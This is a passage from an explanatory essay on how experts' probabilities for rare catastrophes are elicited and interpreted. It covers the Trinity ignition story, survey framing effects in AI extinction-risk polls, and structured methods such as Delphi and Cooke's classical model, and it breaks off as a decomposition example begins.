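# Eliciting experts' probability estimates of rare catastrophic risks, and the role of distrust

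## What a probability of a rare catastrophe means

Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting knowledgeable people to state a belief as a probability or a range. Engineers, regulators and governments use it for harms so rare or so new that their probability can't be worked out from past cases, such as the failure of a particular dam or a global catastrophe. A global catastrophe here means an event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years.

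Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly said he would have stopped the project if the chance of the first atomic bomb destroying the Earth had exceeded about three in a million. This is one of the best-known figures of its kind, and people still cite it as a precedent for weighing such risks, although no calculation appears to have produced it.

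### Compton's three in a million

The worry dates from a small meeting in Berkeley in 1942, where Edward Teller asked whether the heat of a fission bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction through the whole atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon head the Los Alamos laboratory, took a train east to discuss it with Compton, as Wiescher and Langanke relate in *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (2024).

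The public heard of the figure only in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about the episode in a Sunday supplement, *The American Weekly*, after a conversation with Compton. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, published by Inside Science, reprints the passage. In Buck's account, Compton would not go ahead if calculations showed that the chances were more than "approximately three in one million", and they turned out to be "slightly less". Philip Ball, writing in Nautilus, wonders how much of the interview took place, since many of Buck's quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

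The radiation physicist H. C. Dudley used the number in 1975 to warn readers of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The science writer John Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, gives it as one in three million, a ninth of the original figure. Such an error is easy to miss because nobody can check the number against anything.

The story is usually based on a report that Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote in 1946, the year after the test, although Konopinski and others had worked on the problem during the war. A reaction can spread through air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. The main loss comes from X-rays, which hot electrons give off and which escape through the air. The three physicists calculated the rates of gain and loss across a range of temperatures and divided the loss by the gain. The reaction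 dies out if this ratio, which they called the safety factor, is above 1.

Where they lacked data, they exaggerated the danger. For instance, nobody had measured how readily two nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they based their estimate on the full geometrical size of the nucleus. The ratio still stayed above 1 at every temperature. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear weapons, puts its lowest value at about 1.6 in a comment printed in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023). That minimum occurs at a temperature far higher than any bomb then under consideration could reach. Experimenters at Oak Ridge later measured the fusion rates, which Wiescher and Langanke report were lower than assumed in 1946.

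None of this yields a probability of three in a million. A safety factor of 1.6 means that fusion would have to release energy 1.6 times as fast as the already exaggerated rate the physicists assumed before the reaction could keep itself going. It does not measure how likely they were to be wrong by that much. To get a probability, someone would have had to judge how likely errors of different sizes in the physics were, and the three physicists did not attempt this. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent (2002) found no risk estimate in their report, nor any result from which a reader could work one out. The closest the report comes is near the end, where it mentions a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way and asks for further work.

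Hans Bethe, who headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, disputed the story for decades. Time magazine quoted him telling a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In 1976 he went further in a reply to Dudley, writing that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also wrote then that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. But in 2000, in a reply that a colleague passed on to Kent, he suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and called it "far, far too large".

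Kent leans towards the second explanation, because Compton apparently never corrected an article that made him look willing to risk the planet. Under either explanation, there was no calculation. Bethe is an imperfect witness to the mood of 1945, though. Wellerstein suspects that he was sick of the subject and played down the concern. He also notes that in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller had another group redo the analysis from first principles, and the group reached essentially the same conclusion.

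### Frequency and degree of belief

Bethe's remark that ignition is "not a matter of probabilities" is right if probability means frequency, the share of cases in which something happens over many repetitions. Deaths by lightning are rare, but statisticians can count them every year among hundreds of millions of people, so the tiny probability they calculate is as reliable as a larger one. The Trinity test had no such record behind it, and repeating it would not have helped to produce a figure like Compton's. Ten thousand identical tests would give no ignitions if the laws of physics forbid the reaction, while if they allow it, the first test would probably have ignited the atmosphere and prevented any others.

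In 1942, however, the physicists did not yet know which of these worlds they lived in. People who don't know whether something will happen can still expect it more or less strongly, and a probability that measures how strongly they expect it is called a degree of belief. Someone whose degree of belief in an event is three in a million expects it about as strongly as they would expect to draw a red ball, blindfolded, from a million balls of which three are red.

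A person's degree of belief depends on the evidence they have. Bethe told Horgan in 1991 that Compton had never seen Bethe's or Konopinski's calculations. If so, Compton could have been more worried than Bethe without either of them making a mistake.

The probability of an event that has never happened can only be a degree of belief. Engineers may have good frequencies for some of the contributing events, such as a river flooding or a valve sticking, but someone still has to judge how those events combine and whether the list is complete. Compton's number was therefore open to no great objection for being his own judgment. The problem is that it reached the public as the result of a calculation, which gave readers no reason to ask what he knew or how he had arrived at it.

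### Bounds and estimates

A risk bound is a value that someone argues the probability does not exceed, while an estimate is someone's best judgement of the probability. People often confuse the two because they look the same when written down.

A record without disasters puts an upper bound on the risk. Suppose a procedure has run *n* times without disaster. If the chance of disaster per run were greater than 3/*n*, such a record would have had less than a 5% chance of occurring. A thousand uneventful runs are therefore strong evidence against any risk above three in a thousand, and it would take a million to give equally strong evidence against a risk above Compton's figure of three in a million. But the record doesn't show how far below the bound the risk lies. Kent makes this point about the safety reports for particle colliders, which used the long survival of the Moon and the stars to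 bound the risk. Everything in those reports was consistent with a true risk of zero.

Reading a bound as an estimate can therefore make a safe activity look dangerous. The opposite error is to feel reassured just because a bound looks small. To guard against this, Kent proposes asking whether one would still go ahead if the risk were known to equal the bound exactly. If not, the case for safety needs some further argument. A bound is also no more reliable than the assumptions used to derive it.

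Compton's "slightly less" than three in a million has the form of an estimate, but the three in a million at which he would have stopped is a limit on acceptable risk, which physics could not have determined.

The distinction affects how to question an expert. An expert who leans towards danger at every uncertain step, as Konopinski and his colleagues did on purpose, ends up with something close to a bound. That suits a proof of safety but is a poor basis for deciding which of several hazards to fix first, because the ranking then partly reflects who was most cautious. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Public Protection Guidelines* (2022), which set out how a US federal agency manages the safety of its dams, instead call for reasonable best estimates of lives lost, with suitably wide ranges.

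### Yearly, total and conditional risk

Compton's figure was the risk of a single event. Most hazards persist, and then a probability means little without a period attached. If the risk in each year is *p*, and the years are independent, the chance of getting through *n* years is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, and the total risk is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If the risk of a catastrophe is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90.5%, so the total risk is about 9.5%. Adding up the yearly risks would give 10%, which is slightly too high because it counts the full risk in later years even if the catastrophe has already happened. The difference is negligible for very small risks, so one in a million a year is about one in ten thousand a century.

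The formula assumes that the yearly risk is known and constant, which is often false when the probability is a degree of belief. An expert might be 99% sure that a technology is harmless and 1% sure that it carries a 10% risk of catastrophe every year. The expert's probability of catastrophe in the first year is then 0.1%, the same as before. Over a century it rises to only about 1%, because there is a 99% chance that the technology is harmless however long it is used. The risk of igniting the atmosphere was similar, since once the first bomb had failed to do so, another of the same design posed very little further risk. Anyone converting an expert's yearly figure into a total should first find out whether the expert meant a known, constant risk or was unsure what the yearly risk is.

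A conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. The Bureau of Reclamation builds its estimates out of these. Its analysts describe a way in which a dam could fail as a story with definite steps. The reservoir rises to a critical level, for example, seepage begins to carry soil away along the foundation, nothing filters or plugs the leak, emergency work fails, and the dam gives way. They then multiply:

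P(E₁ and E₂ and … Eₙ) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × … × P(Eₙ | all the earlier steps),

where the upright bar means "given". With invented numbers, suppose that the water reaches the critical level in one year out of 100, that erosion then starts one time in 10, that it continues unchecked one time in 10, and that emergency work fails one time in 20. The yearly chance of failure by this route is five in a million. Nobody had to pluck five in a million out of the air. Each judgement was about something a dam engineer can picture.

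The method gives the wrong answer if an expert estimates the probability of a step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Emergency crews may nearly always succeed on an ordinary day, but the calculation requires their chance of success during a flood, with the leak already growing. Using the ordinary figure would make the dam look much safer than it is.

Public statements about risk often don't make clear what the probability is conditional on. The blog post *Film review Oppenheimer (2023), runaway fusion, and runaway AI* (2025) quotes a news report in which the AI safety advocate Max Tegmark gave a 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. That probability is conditional on somebody building such an AI. A person who accepted it, and who thought there was a 50% chance that someone would build one by a given date, would have to assign a 45%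 probability to a threat arising that way by then.

### Calibration

If a person's degree of belief in an event cannot be compared with a frequency for that event, one can still check their forecasts of other events. A person is well calibrated if events they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten, events they give a 70% chance happen about seven times in ten, and so on. For common events, researchers can easily test this by collecting a few hundred forecasts, waiting for the outcomes, and counting how often the events given each probability happened.

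Counting how often the predicted events happen is almost no help in checking a probability of one in a million. Suppose an expert gives that probability to a thousand separate events, and the true chance of each is one in ten thousand. About 90% of the time, none of the thousand will happen, and the expert's record will look perfect even though the estimates were a hundred times too low. Catching the error reliably would take tens of thousands of such forecasts with known outcomes, and nobody makes that many careful judgements about rare disasters.

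Good calibration on common events shows that a person can attach sensible numbers to their own uncertainty, but this skill does not automatically carry over to rare events. A forecaster who can tell 10% from 20% has not shown that they can tell one in a million from one in ten thousand, and may never have had feedback on estimates that small. The dam engineers' chains have another advantage here, because each link is a probability of perhaps one in ten or one in a hundred, a range where testing is at least possible. The product of these probabilities remains untested, and it will be too low if the analysts have overlooked a way for the dam to fail.

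### Who asks for such numbers

The Bureau of Reclamation is responsible for 360 dams and dikes in the western United States whose failure could do serious harm. For each credible way a structure could fail, its teams generally use expert elicitation to estimate the yearly probability, then multiply that by the number of people the flood would probably kill. Managers use the results to help decide whether to modify a dam, investigate it further or leave it alone, and which dams to address first. The bureau regards both the estimates and its own guideline values as inexact, so when an estimate exceeds the guideline, staff still have to argue why action makes sense.

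Nuclear regulators use estimates of the yearly chance that a reactor's core will be damaged, for instance when deciding whether to approve a change to a plant. Operators produce these estimates by combining records of component failures with expert judgement about accidents for which there are no records.

Tegmark has urged AI companies to carry out safety calculations like those done before the Trinity test when they are considering releasing very powerful systems, so the decision at stake is whether to release at all. Konopinski and his colleagues could start from an energy balance that any physicist would accept. There is no comparably settled theory of how an AI system far more capable than people would behave, so experts have to use judgement much earlier in the estimate, when they choose what to model.

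## How the question, the answer scale and the choice of respondents change the number

Whoever writes the question decides what counts as the harm, what period it covers, and what the experts should take for granted. They also choose the answer format and the people to ask. In one experiment, changing the answer format and giving a few examples of rare events cut the median estimate of the probability of human extinction by a factor of about 750,000.

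Much of the evidence on these choices comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions each time. In its best-known result, the median researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing human extinction or something comparably bad. The median in the latest survey was 10%.

### The harm, the period and the condition

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers, who each received one of three versions of the extinction question at random. The general version asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The second named human inability to control advanced AI systems as the cause. The third kept the general wording but added "within the next 100 years".

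Failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so the narrower question shouldn't get a higher probability than the general one. But its median was 10%, against 5% for the general question, and the same pattern had appeared in 2022. Grace (2022), who leads the surveys, found this odd and suggested that it might just reflect different people answering, because the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. Few people answer 7%, so a small shift in opinion can move a median from one round number to the next. But if sampling were the cause, the order could as easily have reversed in 2023, and it stayed the same. Perhaps respondents find it easier to picture losing control of a machine than "future AI advances".

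The median was 5% with or without the 100-year limit. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods treats this as a check on the result, since anyone who puts the risk at 5% over the next century must put it at 5% or more over all time. The medians would also match if respondents paid little attention to the period. Nobody answered both versions of the question, so the data can't separate the two explanations.

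AI Impacts included disempowerment in the question to cover futures that are effectively the end of humanity even if some people survive. As a result, nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to literal extinction. AI Impacts sees some evidence that the share is low, partly because some respondents wrote in other kinds of disaster when given the chance. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that newspapers nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

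Experts' estimates can change greatly with the conditions they are asked to assume. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. When the experts assumed that nobody would take further measures, they put the chance of catastrophe above 10% for 18 of the 24. When they assumed cost-effective precautions, they did so for only five, according to the press release, GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026). The study also defined "catastrophe" far more broadly than a global catastrophe that kills 10% of the world's population. A million deaths were enough, as were financial losses above $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause.

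Two definitions that sound nearly the same can produce very different answers. AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others when it will be possible to automate every occupation. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. In the 2024 survey, the median researcher gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2042 for tasks and by 2098 for occupations, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The gap was wider in 2023, at more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large.

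### Percentages and "1 in X"

The 750,000-fold drop came from an experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute had surveyed 912 college graduates to compare them with the experts and superforecasters (generalists with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) in one of its tournaments. Answering in percentages, the median graduate gave a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI. The institute then gave people from the same sample examples of rare events, such as death by lightning at 1 in 300,000, and asked them to fill in the X in "1 in X". Their median estimate for extinction was 1 in 15 million.

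So the median had fallen from 1 in 20 to one-fiftieth of the chance of being killed by lightning. The typical graduate probably had neither figure in mind before being asked. Most probably had a vague sense that extinction was improbable and looked for a number that would count as improbable on the scale in front of them. A 5% chance looks small on a scale of whole numbers from 0 to 100, but enormous next to 1 in 300,000.

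The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so its result can't show which change mattered. Nor does it show that the lower figure is better, because the lightning example is as much of a hint as the percentage scale, and someone filling in X can add three zeros without much thought. To separate the effects, a researcher would have to give some people the examples with a percentage scale and others the "1 in X" format without examples.

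An employee of the institute, answering readers of *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* in a personal capacity, said that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but thought it had probably affected the tournament's experts and superforecasters less. This is a guess, but a plausible one, since they had spent much longer on the questions.

AI Impacts thinks it unlikely that its respondents say 5% when they mean a minute probability. A researcher whose real estimate is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would enter 0 or 1. Many respondents gave 10% or 50%, which someone who meant a tiny number would be even less likely to choose. Researchers who had thought a lot about the social effects of very capable machines also gave figures similar to or slightly higher than those of researchers who hadn't, whereas one might expect reflection to lower the figures if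 the format had inflated them.

These are good arguments against rounding as an explanation. They are weaker against the possibility that respondents took their number from the scale, because the graduates who said 5% weren't rounding up from 1 in 15 million. The point about reflection is relevant to that possibility, but people who choose to think a lot about AI risk may have been more worried to begin with.

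Rounding mainly distorts low estimates. On a scale of whole percentages, anyone who thinks a risk is below 1% has to answer 0 or 1, so estimates of one in 200 and one in 200 million can be recorded as the same number. AI Impacts concedes that many of its 0% and 1% answers may stand for small fractions of a percent. This hardly affects a median of 5%, but it means the data can't show how worried the least worried researchers are. A multiple-choice question whose lowest option is "under 5%" is even less precise. It can show that someone's estimate is low, but not whether it is below a regulator's limit of one in a million.

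Visual scales have the same problem. On a ten-centimetre line running from 0 to 1, a probability of one in a thousand lies a tenth of a millimetre from the 0. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes how researchers building a medical model asked cancer specialists to mark probabilities on a horizontal line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1. The specialists were uncomfortable with so few labels, and when they had to put several marks on one line, they seemed to space them out to look neat. The researchers also tried asking how many out of 100 patients would show a certain feature. But the disease, cancer of the oesophagus, is rare in the Netherlands, and the specialists struggled to picture 100 such patients, just as anyone would struggle to picture 100 civilisations.

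The MIT and Queensland researchers had their experts divide 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. This format lets experts show uncertainty instead of choosing one outcome. But an expert who had no idea and spread the points evenly would assign 20% to catastrophe, twice the threshold the researchers highlighted. With ten levels, the same expert would assign 10%. The study's experts did not necessarily do this, but the format makes it easy to arrive at a high number.

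Format also changes how large an estimate seems to readers. People tend to find "5%" less alarming than "1 in 20", and "1 in 20" less alarming than "5 in 100". *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends frequencies for risks below 1%, where percentages need decimals, and suggests giving a figure in more than one format. A questioner could likewise show experts their own answers in other formats. An expert who has typed 0.1% may reconsider on seeing that this is 1 in 1,000, or 300 times the lightning figure.

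### "Unlikely" and "fifty-fifty"

When experts answer in words, readers have to work out what probabilities the words mean. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, tries to fix the meanings by assigning each phrase a range. "Unlikely" covers 0 to 33%, so an author can use it for both a one in four chance and a one in a million chance. The lowest phrase, "exceptionally unlikely", covers 0 to 1%. Even that is far too broad for rare catastrophes, because it includes both Compton's three in a million and a risk three thousand times as great.

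Readers don't keep to the ranges anyway. The numbers people assign to such phrases differ notably from person to person and from study to study, according to *Words or Numbers?* (2025), which describes an experiment comparing the IPCC's phrases with precise figures. Mandel and Irwin (2023), two Canadian defence researchers, tested a scheme of this kind on 1,202 people. Some saw probabilities in words, some in numbers, and some in both. Those who saw numbers, with or without words, interpreted the probabilities more closely in line with the scheme and were better at telling low ones from high ones.

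The numbers also reduced what psychologists call the fifty-fifty blip, a cluster of answers at 50% from people who mean that they don't know. Such answers do limited harm when the event is common, but they can outweigh all the others when it is rare. If 90 out of 100 experts put a risk at 0.1% and the other ten, having no idea, say 50%, the mean is about 5%, or fifty times the estimate the 90 gave. The median is still 0.1%, which is one reason to prefer it, though it would also fail if most of the group were guessing.

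An obvious remedy is to let respondents decline to give a number. In 2026 the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers about the risk of AI causing extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%, others called it low, and a further group replied that too little is known to make an estimate. A survey that required a number would have pushed this last group to guess, or lost their responses.

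### From 5% to 10%

AI Impacts ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. It sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at one of six leading AI research venues. Portfolio reports that 2,052 people replied, or about 10%, down from 15% in the previous survey, and that 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the general extinction question was 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

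The doubling in fourteen months has a lot to do with people answering in round numbers. In the 2024 survey, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions gave 10% or more. If about two dozen of them had said 5% instead, the median of the combined answers would have dropped below 10%. In 2023, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51% depending on the question, according to Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart in the journal version of that survey. So the share can have risen by at most 13 percentage points. Researchers probably became somewhat more worried, but the typical researcher's worry did not necessarily double.

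The spread of answers is more informative than either median. Hanania notes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that the 25th percentile in the 2024 survey was 1% and the 75th was 25%. The researchers at those two points published at the same conferences, but one gave a probability of disaster 25 times as high as the other.

The answers were also about 21 months old when they were published, and the field had changed a good deal by then. Staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts drew its list from.

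### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. Dietterich thought almost any answer to these questions could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were analysing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, because the questions asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen.

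The complaint about the assumption doesn't apply to the headline figure, because none of the three extinction questions includes that assumption. In reply to broader concerns about framing, AI Impacts says that it asks about the same thing in several ways so that readers can see how much the wording matters, and that it tested the questions on people who explained aloud how they understood them. Half of the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before extinction came up. Every version of the extinction question still gave a median of at least 5%.

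That is decent evidence that no single loaded phrase produced the number. It can't settle Dietterich's point, though, because every version of the question mentions extinction and asks how likely it is. When a survey by O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as their main one. Portfolio observes that this doesn't contradict AI Impacts' results, since someone can think extinction 5% likely and still worry more, day to day, about other things. It does show that researchers seldom raise the concern unprompted.

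The other main worry is that frightened researchers are keener to answer. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked through how much this could matter in a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). About 40% of respondents had given extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. Suppose that people with this view were three times as likely to respond as everyone else. If their true share among all the researchers is *s*, then

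3*s* / (3*s* + 1 − *s*) = 0.4,

which gives *s* ≈ 0.18. The real share would be less than half of the reported one, and yet nearly a fifth of the field would still see a risk of 10% or more. With an overall response rate of 15%, it would mean that about 33% of the worried researchers answered and 11% of the rest.

AI Impacts thinks a gap that large is implausible. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and the $50 payment gave unworried people a reason to take part. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions. Women did respond less often, at about two-thirds of the average rate, and tended to expect less extreme outcomes, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also responded less often, but they gave higher risk estimates,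 so their absence would have lowered the median.

AI Impacts also looked separately at respondents who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people. Their median was 5% too, so respondents who were already strongly worried about AI can't have produced the result. This is the strongest part of the reply on non-response, but people who have thought little about a subject are also the most likely to give a number created by the question itself, as happened with the college graduates.

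### Asking a different group

In February 2026, the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting for leading figures in AI safety and related fields, surveyed its attendees. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people said 70% or more.

| Who answered | When | What they estimated | Median |
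| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI researchers | 2023 | AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, at any time | 5% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| Summit attendees | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause, before 2100 | 25% |

The choice of respondents does not explain the whole difference. The summit's question covered all causes, including nuclear war and engineered diseases, which should raise the answer, but it stopped at 2100, which should lower it. It also left out the word "severe", and attendees disagreed about what the remaining wording meant. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. A third wondered how much control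 most people have over their own lives even now. AI also progressed during the fourteen months between the summit survey and the researchers' latest answers.

Still, the choice of respondents probably accounts for much of the gap. People who consider the risk of a disaster negligible seldom make a career of preventing it, so a meeting of people who work on prevention will include few who give low estimates. The organisers acknowledged this. A critic went further and argued that the organisers had invited people partly because they shared one cluster of views, which covered perhaps 30% of the thinking in the field. The attendees may still be right, and they may well have thought harder about the subject than anyone else, but their median can't be taken as the opinion of AI experts in general.

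A cleaner comparison keeps the wording fixed and changes only who answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered AI Impacts' question. Their median answer was 10%, the same as the human researchers' in 2024, and the middle 90% of their answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than people gave. This agreement is weak evidence about the risk, because developers train their models on much of the same text, including years of articles about surveys like this one, so the models' answers are far from independent.

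## Structured procedures for drawing estimates from experts

In a formal elicitation, a small panel of experts answers in private and gives reasons. The organisers often let the panel discuss and revise its answers, and they decide in advance how to combine the results. People who run surveys, by contrast, usually accept each respondent's first answer. Formal elicitation can take a lot of work. For a 1990 study of severe accidents at five US nuclear plants, several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years (described in *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz, 2026).

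### From the first question to the final number

The main procedures share most of their steps. *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts* (Hanea, Hemming and Nane, 2021) covers these steps and the evidence for each, which is often thin.

An elicitation starts when a decision-maker needs a number they can't get from the available data. An analyst designs the exercise and a facilitator runs it, and preferably neither has a stake in the decision. At least one specialist who won't be on the panel helps write the questions.

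The usual advice is to recruit between four and ten experts. With fewer than five, one unusual answer can swing the average, and beyond about 12, each extra person adds very little. Researchers have found no correlation between experts' credentials or peer recommendations and the quality of their judgements about uncertain facts, so Hanea and colleagues recommend prioritising variety over eminence when choosing a panel.

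Each question should have an answer that somebody could check, at least in principle. When a probability can be treated as a frequency, they suggest asking for it that way ("out of 1,000 such valves, how many would stick?") and getting low, middle and high values. A range is harder to interpret when the event can happen only once, but they would still ask for one because thinking about why the probability might be higher or lower may improve the best guess. They would use only the best guess in the calculation. They describe this as a sensible intuition that nobody has tested enough.

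The experts then practise on questions with known answers, get feedback, and give their first real estimates privately, with reasons. All the main procedures require this privacy, because otherwise people defer to whoever speaks first or loudest. The steps after this differ between procedures.

| Procedure | Contact between experts | Source of the final number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delphi | Anonymous written feedback over several rounds | A summary of the last round's answers |
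| IDEA | Open discussion after a private first round | An average of private second-round answers |
| SHELF | Open discussion after private first estimates | A distribution that the group agrees on |
| Cooke's classical model | No discussion of the estimates | A weighted average of the first answers |

Delphi is the oldest of these procedures. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed it in the 1950s. Experts answer the questions, a facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of their answers and arguments, and the experts revise. The cycle repeats until the answers settle. Anonymity takes away the advantage of seniority, but the process is slow, with three rounds typically taking three to four months.

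In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two extremes. They then talk to share evidence and find questions they have understood differently, but they are not asked to agree. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) does aim for agreement, so its result is a group judgment that doesn't incorporate any individual's revised estimate.

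Data from several IDEA exercises suggest that experts stay close to their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them, and that discussion usually improves the group's judgement. For SHELF, Hanea and colleagues could cite only one small study, in which a three-person group's judgement was better than each member's initial estimate. They knew of no experiment large enough to show which procedure works best.

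### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft, proposed giving more weight to experts who do better on a test. Alongside the real questions, the analyst asks "seed" questions from the same field, whose answers the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

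The calibration score compares those shares with what happened. Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, gives the formula. If there are *N* seed questions, *pᵢ* is the share of true answers that should fall in interval *i*, and *sᵢ* is the share that did, the analyst calculates

2*N* × Σ *sᵢ* ln(*sᵢ* / *pᵢ*),

where Σ means adding up over the four intervals and ln is the natural logarithm. The result is 0 for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this bad by chance, which the analyst reads from a standard statistical distribution (chi-square with three degrees of freedom). A score near 1 is good and a score near 0 is bad.

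Scoring calibration alone would reward experts whose estimates were uninformative, so Cooke adds an information score that measures how close together an expert's values are. The analyst sets a background range of possible values for each question. With the simplest background distribution, the score for one question is Σ *pᵢ* ln(*pᵢ* / *rᵢ*), where *rᵢ* is the share of the range that interval *i* takes up. The analyst averages this score over the questions. The expert's weight is the calibration score times the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off.

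Suppose two experts answer 20 seed questions, each with a background range from 0 to 100. Expert A always gives 30, 50 and 70 as the three values. Expert B is more confident and always gives 40, 50 and 60. (Real experts would vary their answers, but the arithmetic is the same.)

| | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth below the 5% value | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Truth between the 5% and 50% values | 9 | 8 | 6 |
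| Truth between the 50% and 95% values | 9 | 9 | 6 |
| Truth above the 95% value | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | | 0.83 | 0.006 |
| Information score | | 0.55 | 1.15 |
| Product | | 0.46 | 0.007 |
| Share of the total weight | | 98.5% | 1.5% |

B's ranges are half as wide as A's, which doubles the information score. But the truth fell outside B's ranges eight times in 20, when about two would be expected, so B's calibration score is very low. Calibration usually outweighs information in this way, because calibration scores can differ by factors of hundreds while information scores rarely differ by much. The information score mostly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

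The analyst then uses these weights to average the two experts' distributions for the real question. Any cut-off above 0.006 excludes B. Cooke's method needs a cut-off to make the weights a proper scoring rule in the long run, so that experts can expect the highest weight by stating what they believe. The analyst picks the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions. This choice often also excludes good experts whose knowledge others on the panel already cover.

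### Seed questions and rare events

Hanea and colleagues want seed questions in exactly the same format as the real ones, because they see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. For example, an expert who can estimate last year's count of an equipment failure may not be good at estimating the probability of an accident that has never happened. Matching the format is nearly impossible for rare catastrophes, because seed questions about one-in-a-million events would almost all have the same answer.

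The test is also a poor guide to how an expert handles minute probabilities, as is any record on common events. With 20 questions, a good expert should see about one true answer fall below their 5% value and one above their 95% value. This is enough to catch gross overconfidence, but it doesn't test probabilities far below 5%.

Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, two psychologists who study forecasting, object more broadly that seed questions mostly reward skill at describing probabilities, so a well-calibrated person who knows little can outrank an overconfident specialist. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to pick out good calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration shown on the seed questions would disappear on the real ones. Rae and Alexander (2017) note in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that the dispute was still going 25 years after Cooke first presented the method.

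Cooke's reply is convincing for quantities that resemble the seed questions, but much weaker for rare events, because people need feedback to become calibrated. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, attribute the excellent record of US weather forecasters to plentiful data and constant feedback. Feedback does not help people who ignore it, however. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but they were no better calibrated than anyone else about how often certain hands come up. For rare catastrophes, where there is no feedback, Wright and colleagues think an analyst can do little more than make sure that the experts' probabilities are consistent with one another.

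### Splitting a catastrophe into steps

The chain of conditional probabilities that dam engineers use is a way around this problem. Analysts call it decomposition. Take an invented example in which a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory and causes a global catastrophe. The experts estimate five probabilities, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened:

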